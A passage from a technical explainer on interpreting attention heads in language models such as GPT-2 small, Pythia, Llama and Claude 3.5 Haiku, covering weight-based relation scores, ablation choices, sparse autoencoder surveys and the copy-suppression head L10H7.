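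Elhelo and Geva tested the scores on prompts such as "This is a document about England". They multiplied each head's output at the last position by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the related word, here " London", was in the top k. They then correlated this result with the score from the weights across heads. They ran the test once with the head forced to attend only to the source word, here "England", and once with its normal attention.

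| Relation | Llama 3.1 8B, forced | Llama 3.1 8B, normal | GPT-2 xl, forced | GPT-2 xl, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Product by company | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The test with forced attention is less demanding. It mainly checks that a token's effective embedding resembles the vector that a head actually receives several layers into the model. The results with normal attention also depend on the QK matrix, which MAPS doesn't examine, and this is probably why the correlation for name copying falls in GPT-2 xl.

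The method works very well for product by company in GPT-2 xl, so the weak correlation in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't mean that it fails on this relation in general. The best head in the Llama model scores only 0.18 on the relation, compared with 0.65 in GPT-2 xl, so there may be little to detect. The low score can't be the full explanation, because word to homophone has a best score of just 0.08 in the same model and a correlation of 0.85.

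The same method works about as well for words that the tokenizer splits. Elhelo and Geva repeated the test with multi-token inputs on three models, and in 53 of 64 comparisons the correlation was higher than before or at most 0.05 lower.

A head's behaviour can depend heavily on the prompt. L8H11 in GPT-2 small has a relation score of 0.88 for name copying, but on prompts of the form "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promoted the name only 23% of the time. When the prompt gave examples of names repeated after an arrow, this rose to 92%. L8H11 is also one of the heads that copy initials into acronyms. The two output labels are compatible because both involve copying, and a researcher's choice between them may depend on the task they started with.

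The strongest evidence that the scores matter for predictions comes from ablation. In Pythia 12B, Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the 75 heads with the highest country-to-capital scores to zero at the last position of prompts such as "The capital of France is". Accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.00. Accuracy was 0.95 when they removed 75 random heads instead. Removing the high-scoring heads hardly changed accuracy on control tasks, which went from 0.89 to 0.90, so those heads were not important for everything.

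Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B pass the 15% threshold for this relation, so more than half of the 75 heads don't count as implementing it under MAPS. The experiment therefore supports the ranking of heads more than the threshold. The effect was less specific for some other relations. Removing the heads for comparatives, such as "big" to "bigger", cut accuracy on that task from 0.91 to 0.20, but also cut accuracy on control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63.

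In the Llama models, removing the identified heads sometimes had little effect on accuracy. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 133 heads identified as mapping countries to languages lowered accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.90. In the 8B model, removing 54 heads identified as mapping English to Spanish raised it slightly. Other components may be able to implement the same relations, or those heads may implement them only in other contexts.

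### Describing a head without a list of relations

A head may implement a relation that nobody thought to list. The obvious way to find it is to read the largest entries in the OV table, but tokens with long embedding vectors tend to have large entries whatever the head does, and most of the top entries may come from just a few rows. Elhelo and Geva first select the tokens on which the head acts most strongly, using the saliency ratio:

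σₜ = ‖eₜVO‖ / ‖eₜ‖

The saliency ratio is the length of a token's vector after multiplication by the OV matrix, divided by its length before, so a token with a long embedding gets no advantage. In GPT-2 xl, the lists from this ratio overlapped with lists of the largest entries by only 1% on average.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* found that heads tend to write more informative words more strongly. It measured the informativeness of 800 words by how much each one changed a model's answers to 150 questions. More informative words, such as "Newton" as opposed to "he", had larger components along the directions that OV matrices respond to. A list of a head's most salient tokens may therefore favour names and specialised terms in general, as well as tokens particular to that head.

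For each head, MAPS takes the 30 most salient tokens and the five highest-scoring output tokens for each, then prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe any pattern. In Pythia 6.9B, L16H11 maps "week" to "months", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decades", which GPT-4o described as extending time periods. L22H13 maps terms such as "retinal" and "mandibular" to "eye" and "dental". L26H2 in GPT-2 xl links science fiction and fantasy words, such as "Jedi" and "lightsaber".

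GPT-4o reported a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads in these two models. The figure was between 60% and 96% in middle and upper layers, but 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads compute general-purpose features for later layers, which a list of output tokens wouldn't reveal.

Five graduate students checked a sample of 272 heads, counting a pattern only if it covered at least 20 of the 30 tokens. In 80% of cases, they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If the sample is representative, GPT-4o reported a nonexistent pattern for about 17% of all heads and missed a real one for about 3%. The share with a visible pattern would then be close to 48%, instead of 62%. When there was a visible pattern, the students rated fewer than 2% of GPT-4o's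 descriptions as poor.

Most of the errors therefore come from describing noise, which a newer model might do less often. One could measure the problem directly by giving the model lists from random matrices.

### Model size and heads in several categories

Many heads pass the threshold for relations in more than one of the four categories. Elhelo and Geva report these shares of all the heads that MAPS classified:

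| Model | Parameters | Heads in several categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 1.5 billion | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 billion | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 11% |
| Pythia 12B | 12 billion | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 11% |

Elhelo and Geva conclude that the share generally falls as models get larger. Small models having fewer heads can't fully explain this, since GPT-2 xl has 1,200 heads and the larger Pythia 6.9B has only 1,024. They treat Llama 3.1 8B as an exception and suggest that its grouped-query attention may be responsible. In this design, several heads share the same key and value matrices, and heads in a group often implement the same relations.

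The table is weak evidence that size affects the share. Comparisons within a family isolate size best because the models have similar designs and training data. The share is 20% in both Pythia models, although one is nearly twice as large as the other, and 11% in both Llama models, although one is almost nine times as large. All of the decline occurs between families, which differ in many ways besides size. Grouped-query attention can't explain why only the 8B model departs from the trend, because the 70B model has it too. But if grouping lowers the share, the 70B model's 11% may have nothing to do with its size.

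The shares also depend on the test. A head that copies loosely might qualify for several categories because the words in each pair are close together, and MAPS can only count the relations on its list. *Beyond Components* (2025) split the matrices of the name mover L9H6 into singular vectors and found that the head also has separate directions for distinguishing meanings, marking important entities and starting a sequence.

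### What an OV table leaves out

MAPS can detect only operations that can be expressed as pairs of single tokens, so it misses idioms, for example, and anything to do with position. It also assumes that the vectors inside the model use the same directions as the output vocabulary. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this the main limitation of reading internal vectors as tokens. The problem is likely to be worst in early layers, whose output passes through many other components before it reaches the unembedding.

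The table ignores the QK matrix, so it treats every token as equally likely to receive attention. The bracket entries in the Nietzsche model show the risk of this, and a list of salient tokens could likewise describe what a head would do with words it almost never attends to.

The tables also omit the bias terms, which has a more limited effect. If b_V is the bias added to each value, the head's output is

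Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(zⱼV + b_V)O = Σⱼ aᵢⱼzⱼVO + b_VO

where aᵢⱼ are the attention weights. They sum to one, so the head adds b_VO to every output, wherever it attends. This constant can't make the head respond differently to "France" and "Egypt", but it can change which tokens come top in both rows. The output bias is a constant too.

### Finding heads by topic

Many heads promote words from a particular subject without implementing a neat relation between pairs. *Head Pursuit* finds them from their outputs on real text, which also takes account of where they attend. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, ran Mistral-7B on trivia questions and recorded each head's output for every question. They then looked for a short list of tokens whose unembedding vectors could jointly reproduce those outputs:

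1. Choose the token whose vector best matches the outputs over all the questions.
2. Find the combination of the chosen vectors that comes closest to the outputs.
3. Subtract this combination, and repeat with what remains.

Taking the tokens with the highest logits tends to give several versions of the same word. The subtraction avoids this because once a word is on the list, its near-duplicates explain little of what remains. The first five tokens for L25H14 were all months. Those for L24H20 were nationalities, and those for L18H27 included "Soviet", "Obama" and "Biden".

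To find the heads for a given topic, Basile and colleagues rank heads by how much of the variation in their outputs that topic's words alone can explain. They tested the ranking by reversing the sign of the selected heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads (0.8% of the total) noticeably lowered Mistral's performance on questions whose answer is a country, while performance on other questions fell more slowly. Reversing random heads had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen by their average logit for country names also lowered performance, but equally on both kinds of question.

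The method also works for less sharply defined topics. Reversing 32 heads associated with offensive words reduced toxic responses to 66% of the original number on one set of prompts and 49% on another. Reversing random heads instead changed it to 113% and 95%. In LLaVA-NeXT, a model that describes images, reversing 16 heads removed nearly all colour words from captions, so that "a pink sweater" became "a sweater". Multiplying the heads' outputs by five made colour words more common.

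Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it, because the reversed head makes the topic less likely to come up. These results show that the heads can control how often a topic comes up, but probably overstate how much the model normally relies on those heads. The ranking also depends on the word list, and an incomplete list can favour the wrong heads.

A head can promote words that describe the kind of answer needed rather than the answer itself. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found this with a prompt asking which company makes the Game Boy Advance. Several heads promoted words such as "company", "companies" and "firm", and another promoted "game". A relation score for product by company would give these heads no credit, because it counts only the company's name.

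Other groups of heads differ in whether they transmit a word's meaning or its spelling. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) summed the OV matrices of 80 heads in Llama-2-7b that copy meanings and, separately, those of 80 that copy exact tokens. They used each sum to transform the model's internal vectors before doing word arithmetic, such as Athens − Greece + China, which should give Beijing. The sum from the heads that copy meanings raised accuracy from 47% with the untransformed vectors to 80%. The sum from the heads that copy tokens worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

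How much heads specialise by topic may vary with the model. Campregher and colleagues found that the effect of the copy-suppressing heads depended more on the subject of the prompt in Pythia 6.9B than in GPT-2 small. They compared only one model of each size, from different families, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone. The figures on heads in several categories have the same weakness.

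## Checking a label on text and by intervention

A label that someone reads off a head's weights is a hypothesis about what the head does when the model runs. Researchers test labels in five main ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What it can refute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A second measure from the weights | A label that rests on a few striking entries | Whether the head behaves this way in a running model |
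| Attention on ordinary text | A label for behaviour that hardly ever occurs | Why the head attends there, and whether it matters |
| Controlled prompts | A wrong guess about which property of the text the head responds to | What the head does on other text |
| Ablation or patching | A claim that the model's output depends on the head | The role of a head that other heads can replace |
| Prediction on new inputs | A label that is too vague, too broad or too narrow | Behaviour that the new inputs don't cover |

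### Frequent word pairs in the first layer

Kamoda and colleagues compared the first layer's token-token scores with counts of adjacent tokens in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. For each query token, they used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a head's scores separate the tokens that often come just before the query from all the others. AUROC is roughly the probability that one of those tokens scores higher than a token drawn from the rest of the vocabulary. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. For the query "iens", L0H7 scored 0.90 and L0H1 scored 0.57.

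Averaging over all query tokens gives one figure per head. The roles in this table come from the LessWrong post *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*.

| Head | Role from the hand analysis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| L0H7 | Split words | 0.88 |
| L0H11 | Context (best guess) | 0.81 |
| L0H6 | Split words | 0.79 |
| L0H0 | Context | 0.73 |
| L0H4 | Split words | 0.69 |
| L0H3 | Split words | 0.63 |
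| L0H10 | Same token | 0.62 |
| L0H2 | Context | 0.55 |
| L0H8 | Context | 0.44 |
| L0H1 | Same token | 0.40 |
| L0H9 | Scope | 0.40 |
| L0H5 | Same token | 0.29 |

Comparing each of the four split-word heads with each of the other eight gives 32 pairs, and the split-word head has the higher figure in 27 of them. Four heads picked at random would reach 27 or more only about 4% of the time, so the test supports the group as a whole.

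All five exceptions involve L0H11 or L0H0. L0H11's second place suggests that it may complete words or phrases after all, but its token-token scores may instead be higher for common tokens in general. Common tokens precede almost everything, so such a head would get a high AUROC without matching any particular pair. This test leaves out the bias-token term, which roughly cancels the general preferences of L0H11 and L0H0. Repeating the test with that term included would show which explanation is right. L0H7 needs the same check, though its lists of word beginnings are good evidence by themselves.

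The low figures for L0H1 and L0H5 fit their label, since a word seldom follows a copy or close variant of itself. L0H10's 0.62 fits less well. The test also can't distinguish split words from ordinary phrases, because " of" before " the" counts the same as " sap" before "iens". It uses the same token-token scores as the hand-made lists, so it can't reveal errors caused by what those scores omit.

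### Three lists of duplicate-token heads

Wang and colleagues' list of duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated token to its earlier copy, provides a more independent check on the same-token group. Their list contains L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* lists L0H5 instead of L0H10.

Together, the two studies name three heads in the first layer, the same three that the LessWrong author had put in the same-token group without using any text. Only L0H1 is on every list. The disagreement over the other two may come from the test inputs. L0H5 attends more to copies near the start of the text, so its score could depend on where the copies are. L0H10 also attends to words that are similar but not identical.

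### What averages over ordinary text can hide

Kamoda and colleagues recorded attention on OpenWebText with the query at position 500 and found that L0H1 mostly attended to the current token. This is consistent with its label, because L0H1 attends to the current token whenever there is no earlier copy of it. But anyone who saw only the average would probably describe L0H1 as not using context.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* scored every head in GPT-2 small on how close it comes to attending only to the current token. L0H3 scored highest, although its token lists link the parts of split words. Both findings can be true because most words in ordinary text are single tokens and don't need completing. Kamoda and colleagues point out that a word-completing head has to act selectively on split words, and they leave explaining this selection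 from the weights to future work. A fair test of L0H3 would use only split words and measure how often the head attends to the correct beginning.

High average attention is also a poor guide to a head's importance. Kadem and Zheng recount that when researchers removed heads one at a time, those with the highest attention weights were not necessarily the ones that mattered most for the task.

### A survey of all 144 heads with sparse autoencoders

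Instead of starting from the weights, one can look for patterns in what each head writes on real text. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to do this for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small:

1. Run the model on text and record the outputs of a layer's 12 heads side by side, before the multiplication by O. Each head supplies 64 numbers, so the combined vector has 768.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild this vector from a small number of features at a time.
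3. Divide each feature's direction into 12 slices, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature.
4. For each head, take the ten features with the longest slices, read passages in which they are active, and look for a common theme.

The labeller mostly didn't know which heads other researchers had already studied, so agreement with earlier labels is meaningful. All ten features for L4H11 indicated a previous-token head, and all ten for L6H9 indicated an induction head, which copies the token that followed an earlier appearance of the current token. Eight of ten features for L3H0 involved duplicate tokens, which matches Wang and colleagues' list.

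The survey also gives some support to the first layer's context labels, which were among the least certain. Six of the top ten features for L0H8 tracked the subject of the text, including one for cars. The LessWrong author had earlier identified cars as a topic for this head by reading its weights.

The top features became more abstract up to layer 9, where L9H0 had features for actions related to eyes, and then became less abstract. Layers 5 and 6 were the hardest to interpret. Several heads that are important for the sentences about Mary and John showed no features related to that task, possibly because the task is not their main function.

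Ten features per head are too few to establish a head's full role, and a single head's slice misses behaviour that several heads produce together. The researchers treated their labels as rough guides and tested one of them further. Layer 5 has two induction heads, and their top features suggested that L5H5 needs only one matching token before copying what followed, whereas L5H1 needs at least two.

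The first test used random repeated tokens. L5H1's attention to the predicted token rose sharply once at least two tokens matched, and L5H5's rose more gradually. The second test used passages from ordinary text with a long match, edited so that only one token still matched. L5H1's average attention to the copied token fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's stayed at about 0.45. If L5H1 were an ordinary induction head, the edit should have had little effect on its attention.

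Similar tests on other heads gave messier results, often because the first label was too broad. One head was labelled "succession" but dealt only with successive whole numbers. Searching text for every kind of succession found many cases where the head did nothing, so the partly correct label looked wrong.

### Explaining a single attention score with features

The survey describes what heads write. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, apply features to the other half of a role, asking why a head attended to a particular token. They use sparse autoencoders to write the vectors at the two positions as sums of features:

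x = Σ aᵢfᵢ + c + r
y = Σ bⱼgⱼ + d + s

Here x is the query position's vector and y is the key position's. The fᵢ and gⱼ are feature directions, aᵢ and bⱼ are their strengths in this text, c and d are constants, and r and s are the errors that the autoencoders leave. Putting these into xWyᵀ and multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features,

aᵢbⱼ(fᵢWgⱼᵀ)

plus terms that involve the constants or the errors. All the terms together add up to the attention score, so an analyst can list the pairs in order of size and read the largest.

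They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In the relevant heads, the key side at "Sally" had a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers reduced this feature only in those heads' key calculation. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This is strong evidence that the heads use the feature on this prompt, though it doesn't establish that finding relatives' names is their general role.

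The intervention required changing 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention weights of all the others, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

A list of feature pairs explains an attention score but not the resulting attention weight. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the score of every other token, and finding that cause still requires inspecting the other positions by hand. The error terms can also be large, and they have no readable description.

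### HeadVis and loose forms of induction

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that combines several of these checks. The tool plots a model's heads by a chosen measure, shows their attention on passages from a broad dataset, and lists feature pairs for any two tokens. In Anthropic's own version, users can also type new sentences and see where a head attends. Anthropic has released the interface code, and a demonstration covers every head in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. The published case studies use Claude 3.5 Haiku.

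HeadVis includes an induction score, which averages a head's attention in the places where literal copying would require it. High-scoring heads in Haiku's early layers tend to copy literally. Some heads in the middle layers follow the same scheme but match related tokens instead of identical ones. They match words across languages, opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

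Luger and colleagues call this fuzzy induction. In one of their examples, a line of a poem ends in "gleam", a word that hasn't appeared before, yet the head attends from it to the line break after "dream". The largest feature pair joins a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line to a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head still reads a line break and makes another one more likely, as in literal induction, so only the QK half is fuzzy.

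The induction score counts only matches between identical tokens, so a low score refutes the label "copies repeated sequences" but not "copies what followed something similar". Anyone using the score has to decide which of these labels they are testing.

### Same-set suppression

A label can pass a controlled test and still describe only part of a head, as happened with another head in Haiku's middle layers. The tokens it attends to most are place names, with some people and sports teams. The passages didn't reveal much more. In one, the head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for.

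This suggested that the head avoids attending between things that belong together, so Luger and colleagues wrote sentences to test the idea. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, when one is in another country. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. If the head's attention didn't depend on geography, this would happen about 20% of the time.

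The query and key vectors show the same pattern. The researchers computed query vectors for countries and key vectors for cities in short fixed phrases, and subtracted the average of each. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before multiplication by Q and K, the average similarity between a country and its own cities was 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign of the similarity. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. The token lists for L0H9 in GPT-2 small show a similar pattern.

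But many examples in ordinary text didn't fit this label. Some had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region with no odd one out.

In one confusing example, a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". The largest feature pair joined an Ivory Coast feature in the query to a Zambian feature in the key. The key contained a Zambian feature because an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at that position. A label that refers only to the two visible tokens could not have predicted this attention.

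Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, as the label predicts. With 51 other African countries, attention was usually above 0.08, but the median was only 0.27. The fact that Ivory Coast is a different country from Zambia therefore explains why the attention isn't close to zero, but not why it is as high as 0.87.

The controlled sentences are strong evidence that the head contains this mechanism. They can't show how much of the head's behavior the mechanism explains, because the researchers chose sentences in which the mechanism would be visible.

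### What narrow prompts conceal

The opposite error is to find a head through one task and name it after that task. L10H7 in GPT-2 small has two such names, "negative name mover" and "factual recall head", and neither describes what the head does outside those tasks.

Luger and colleagues examined a head in Haiku that earlier work had identified as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. They searched ordinary text for the passages where this head's attention was strongest, and none of the top passages contained a multiple-choice question. The head seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant to what comes next, such as a label in a classification task or the next speaker in a dialogue. They think this is probably a single broad role, but they could not state it precisely enough to test it on every example.

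### How the replacement affects an ablation

Ablation replaces a head's output, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Zero-ablation replaces the output with zero. Suppose a head writes 5 along some direction for every input. This constant conveys no information about the input, but later layers have adapted to it during training, so removing it may do damage that would make a useless head look important. The value biases in GPT-2's heads add constants of this kind.

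Mean-ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many inputs. If a head always writes 5, the average is 5 and nothing changes, which is the right result. But if a head writes 3 for half of all inputs and −3 for the other half, the average is 0, a value that later layers don't normally receive. Some of the damage from ablation may then come from this unusual value rather than from the lost information.

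The average also depends on the texts used to compute it. If every prompt calls for a person's name, the average output still contains whatever the head contributes to predicting names in general. The ablation then removes only what varies from prompt to prompt, so the head may seem irrelevant to the task even though it helps on every prompt.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, choose the constant that leaves the model with the lowest average loss. Zero and the mean are both constants too, so on the same data neither can give a smaller increase in loss:

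Δ_optimal ≤ Δ_mean and Δ_optimal ≤ Δ_zero

The difference between one of the other two and the optimal value is damage that a better replacement would have avoided.

Patching replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, called the donor. This keeps the output realistic, but it also carries over information from the donor. If the donor mentions Alice, an apparent improvement may come from inserting Alice rather than from removing the original name.

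Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, designed a replacement that avoids this. They studied Pythia models early in training, when the models complete the sentences about Mary and John with the wrong name more often than the right one. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name above the wrong one only 31.7% of the time. They selected heads that seemed to cause the error and replaced each head's output with its average over separate prompts. These prompts repeated no name and used many pairs of names in both orders, so no single name could dominate the average. The replacement raised the right name's logit relative to the wrong one by 0.18 to 0.80 in the four models they tested.

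This showed that the heads contributed to the error but not that they copied names. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin changed only the value vectors that these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, replacing them with values from a prompt that had a different name there. In all four models, the heads' contribution moved from the original name towards the substituted one. If a head had made the repeated name more likely for some unrelated reason, its contribution wouldn't have moved in this way.

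Replacing the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name with the vector from a matched prompt improved the early 160M model's logit difference by 0.95. Random vectors of the same length, used as a control, improved it by 0.92. The benefit therefore came from removing the original vector, not from the name in the matched prompt. In the fully trained model, the same two replacements worsened the logit difference by 4.12 and 4.13.

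A label may also apply to only one stage of training. The head that lowers the repeated name's logit in the finished 160M model gave that name less than 1% of its attention at the early stage and had almost no direct effect on the logit. When Dahiya and Blondin copied the mature head's parameters into the early versions of three Pythia models, they got 35% to 68% of the total improvement that training eventually brought.

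Redundancy can make any kind of ablation misleading. Kadem and Zheng note that if two heads do the same work, removing either one may change little while removing both has a large effect. A small effect from one ablation is therefore weak evidence against a label. Redundancy may explain some of Elhelo and Geva's ablation results in the Llama models.

### L10H7, a thoroughly tested label

L10H7 in GPT-2 small has one of the best-supported labels in the field. According to *Copy Suppression*, when earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict " love" again. L10H7 lowers the logit of " love", which makes " war" more likely.

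The output half of the label comes from the OV table. For 98.86% of tokens, the token itself is among the 5% whose logits fall most when the head attends to it. Testing the attention half required a query that represents a predicted token rather than the current one, so the researchers used the predicted token's unembedding vector as the query and effective embeddings as the keys. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token's own key scored highest.

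GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that simply matched similar vectors could also have produced this result. But when the researchers used effective embeddings for both query and key, tokens matched themselves much less well, so L10H7 does respond specifically to predictions.

Next they looked at real text. They sampled from the 5% of cases in OpenWebText where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of the head's benefit to the model. A case counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

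1. Before L10H7, one of the model's ten most likely next tokens had already appeared in the text.
2. That token was among the two that L10H7 attended to most.
3. That token was among the ten whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three.

The most demanding test removes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression and measures how much of its effect remains. The head's output at each position is a sum of vectors, one from each token it attends to. The test keeps only the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and replaces the rest with averages. It also reduces each remaining vector to its component along the attended token's unembedding vector, and keeps that component only if it is negative.

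They compared the model's predictions before and after this restriction using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The share of the effect explained is

1 − D_restricted / D_removed

where D_removed is the average divergence when mean-ablation removes the head's direct effect on the output altogether. The result was 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most, it was 88.1%.

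Restricting only which tokens contribute left 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what the head writes left 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part is in what the head writes. Some of it may be suppression of related words. According to *All's Fair in Love and Love* (McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, 2023), a post that accompanies the paper, L10H7 also acts on tokens that differ from the predicted one in capitalisation, number or tense, more than the similarity of their embeddings would suggest.

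The restriction on tokens is fairly lenient because it keeps the head's real attention weights. It tests whether copy suppression describes which tokens matter, not whether the proposed mechanism produces the attention. A stricter version, which rebuilt the queries from the unembedding vectors of predicted tokens, recovered less of the effect. *Copy Suppression* also doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly. Its percentage covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, although most of the head's effect on the model's loss is direct.

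Ablating L10H7 understates its importance, because L11H10 can then suppress the token that L10H7 would have suppressed. Both heads suppress less when researchers remove the name movers, because there is less copying to suppress. This weaker suppression accounts for 39% of the model's recovery.

L10H7 also shows why a test of attention alone is insufficient. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that L10H7 has a high induction score. In a repeated sequence, earlier heads predict the token that followed the current one last time. L10H7 attends to that token as an induction head would, but lowers its logit instead of raising it.

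### Later criticism of the L10H7 label

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an undated review of this evidence, praises the copy-suppression label for making the specific prediction that removing the head should increase wrong repetitions and not merely make the model worse in general. It criticises the use of a single ablation method and the lack of confidence intervals, and notes that the researchers never amplified the head to see whether the model then repeated itself too rarely. It also argues that copy suppression might be a side effect of a broader role, such as correcting predictions in general.

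Campregher and colleagues partly answer the point about amplification. When they strengthened L10H7 and L11H10, the model could suppress a correct answer that the prompt had stated. The review also wrongly states that only GPT-2 small was tested. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that the attention test on predicted tokens picked out most clearly were among the three that most oppose the right name in the Mary and John task. *Copy Suppression* also reports weaker cases in Pythia, but its researchers acknowledge that they don't understand the mechanism in these other models.

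The objection that the head has a broader role is harder to answer, because the 76.9% figure limits how much more of the direct effect a different description could explain but can't show why the head exists. *Copy Suppression* found that removing L10H7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This fits a head that restrains overconfidence, but it would also happen if the head only corrected crude copying by earlier layers.

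The researchers proposed checking whether heads that suppress copying form at the same time as the copying itself. Dahiya and Blondin found that in Pythia, the copying of repeated names was already harmful before the suppressing head became effective. That order is consistent with the head correcting earlier copying, though the evidence comes from a single task.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found copy-suppressing heads in tiny models that sort lists of numbers. These heads are in the same layer as the copying heads they oppose, so they don't receive the copying heads' output and can't respond to errors in it. Instead, they seem to make small adjustments to that output for all numbers. Heads with the same label may therefore have different purposes in different models.

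### Predicting attention on new text

A label is easiest to refute when it is used to predict what a head will do on text that nobody consulted when writing the label. Even a simple test of this kind can expose an error. One of Haiku's heads links the two tokens of years such as 1776, among other things, and its feature pairs suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the strong attention stopped at 1986.

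Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, make labels precise by writing them as computer programs. They gave a language model a summary of a head's attention on children's stories and asked it for a Python program that predicts the head's attention weights from the text alone. They scored each program on other stories by its overlap with the real weights:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

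Here A is the real attention weight for a pair of tokens, Â is the predicted one, and the sums cover all pairs. The score is 1 when the real and predicted patterns are identical.

For GPT-2 small, the programs written for individual heads had an average overlap of 0.46. Choosing the best program for each head from the whole collection raised this to 0.61 (the paper gives 69% elsewhere). For 95.8% of heads, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head. So a plausible description based on a head's own examples was usually not the best one available, and the same may be true of labels written by people.

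A program can also overlap highly with a head's attention while missing the head's function. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token in the text, as many GPT-2 heads nearly do, and uses the other 10% to find an earlier name. A program that always predicts the first token scores 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.82, even though it ignores names. Programs of this kind fit a substantial share of GPT-2 small's heads.

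Hayes and colleagues replaced real attention weights in the running model with the programs' predictions, starting with the best-fitting heads. The heads kept their own V and O matrices, so this tests only where they attend. For comparison, the researchers also set the same heads' outputs to zero. In GPT-2 small, on children's stories, using the programs increased prediction error less than zeroing the outputs did, whatever share of heads they replaced in the tests. Programs from the wrong category were far worse than either, and increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, more than tenfold once they had replaced 5% to 10% of heads.

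On multiple-choice questions, however, GPT-2 small did about equally well whether its heads were replaced with programs or with zeros, until roughly half of them had been replaced. Good performance up to that point is weak evidence that the programs were right, because the questions hardly depended on the replaced heads.

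## Detecting heads that share a role and heads that have several

L10H7 is unusual because one description covers most of what it does. More often, several heads fit the same label or one head needs several. A set of roles is clean if it passes three tests:

1. One role per head: a single description covers everything a head does.
2. One head per role: no two heads fit the same description.
3. Full coverage: the descriptions together account for what the heads do.

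Nothing in training pushes a model to pass these tests, and most of the evidence suggests that real models don't.

### Overlap in GPT-2's first layer

The first layer of GPT-2 small has more than one head for some roles. L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7 all find the beginnings of split words, and most of the beginnings that one finds also rank highly in another. They cover slightly different parts of the vocabulary, but hand analysis of the layer produced no description that distinguishes them.

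The context heads L0H0, L0H2 and L0H8 overlap less because each favours different topics. In one comparison on the same query tokens, L0H8 found most of the related words, L0H2 added a few that L0H8 missed, and L0H0 found almost nothing.

Whether these three heads share a role depends on how narrow the label is. "Clarifies context" fits all of them. "Clarifies context about cars and drugs" fits only L0H8, but then L0H8 seems to have two roles, since cars and drugs have little to do with each other. Narrower labels tend to reduce the number of heads that share a role and increase the number that have several.

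The layer also has a small exception to one role per head, because L0H10 attends to copies of most tokens but, for pronouns, attends to possible referents. Nobody has measured coverage for the layer as a whole. The label for L0H11 is a guess, and all 12 labels describe only where the heads attend.

Heads in later layers also share roles. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads involved in completing the sentences about Mary and John, and sorted them into seven classes.

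### Comparing token lists

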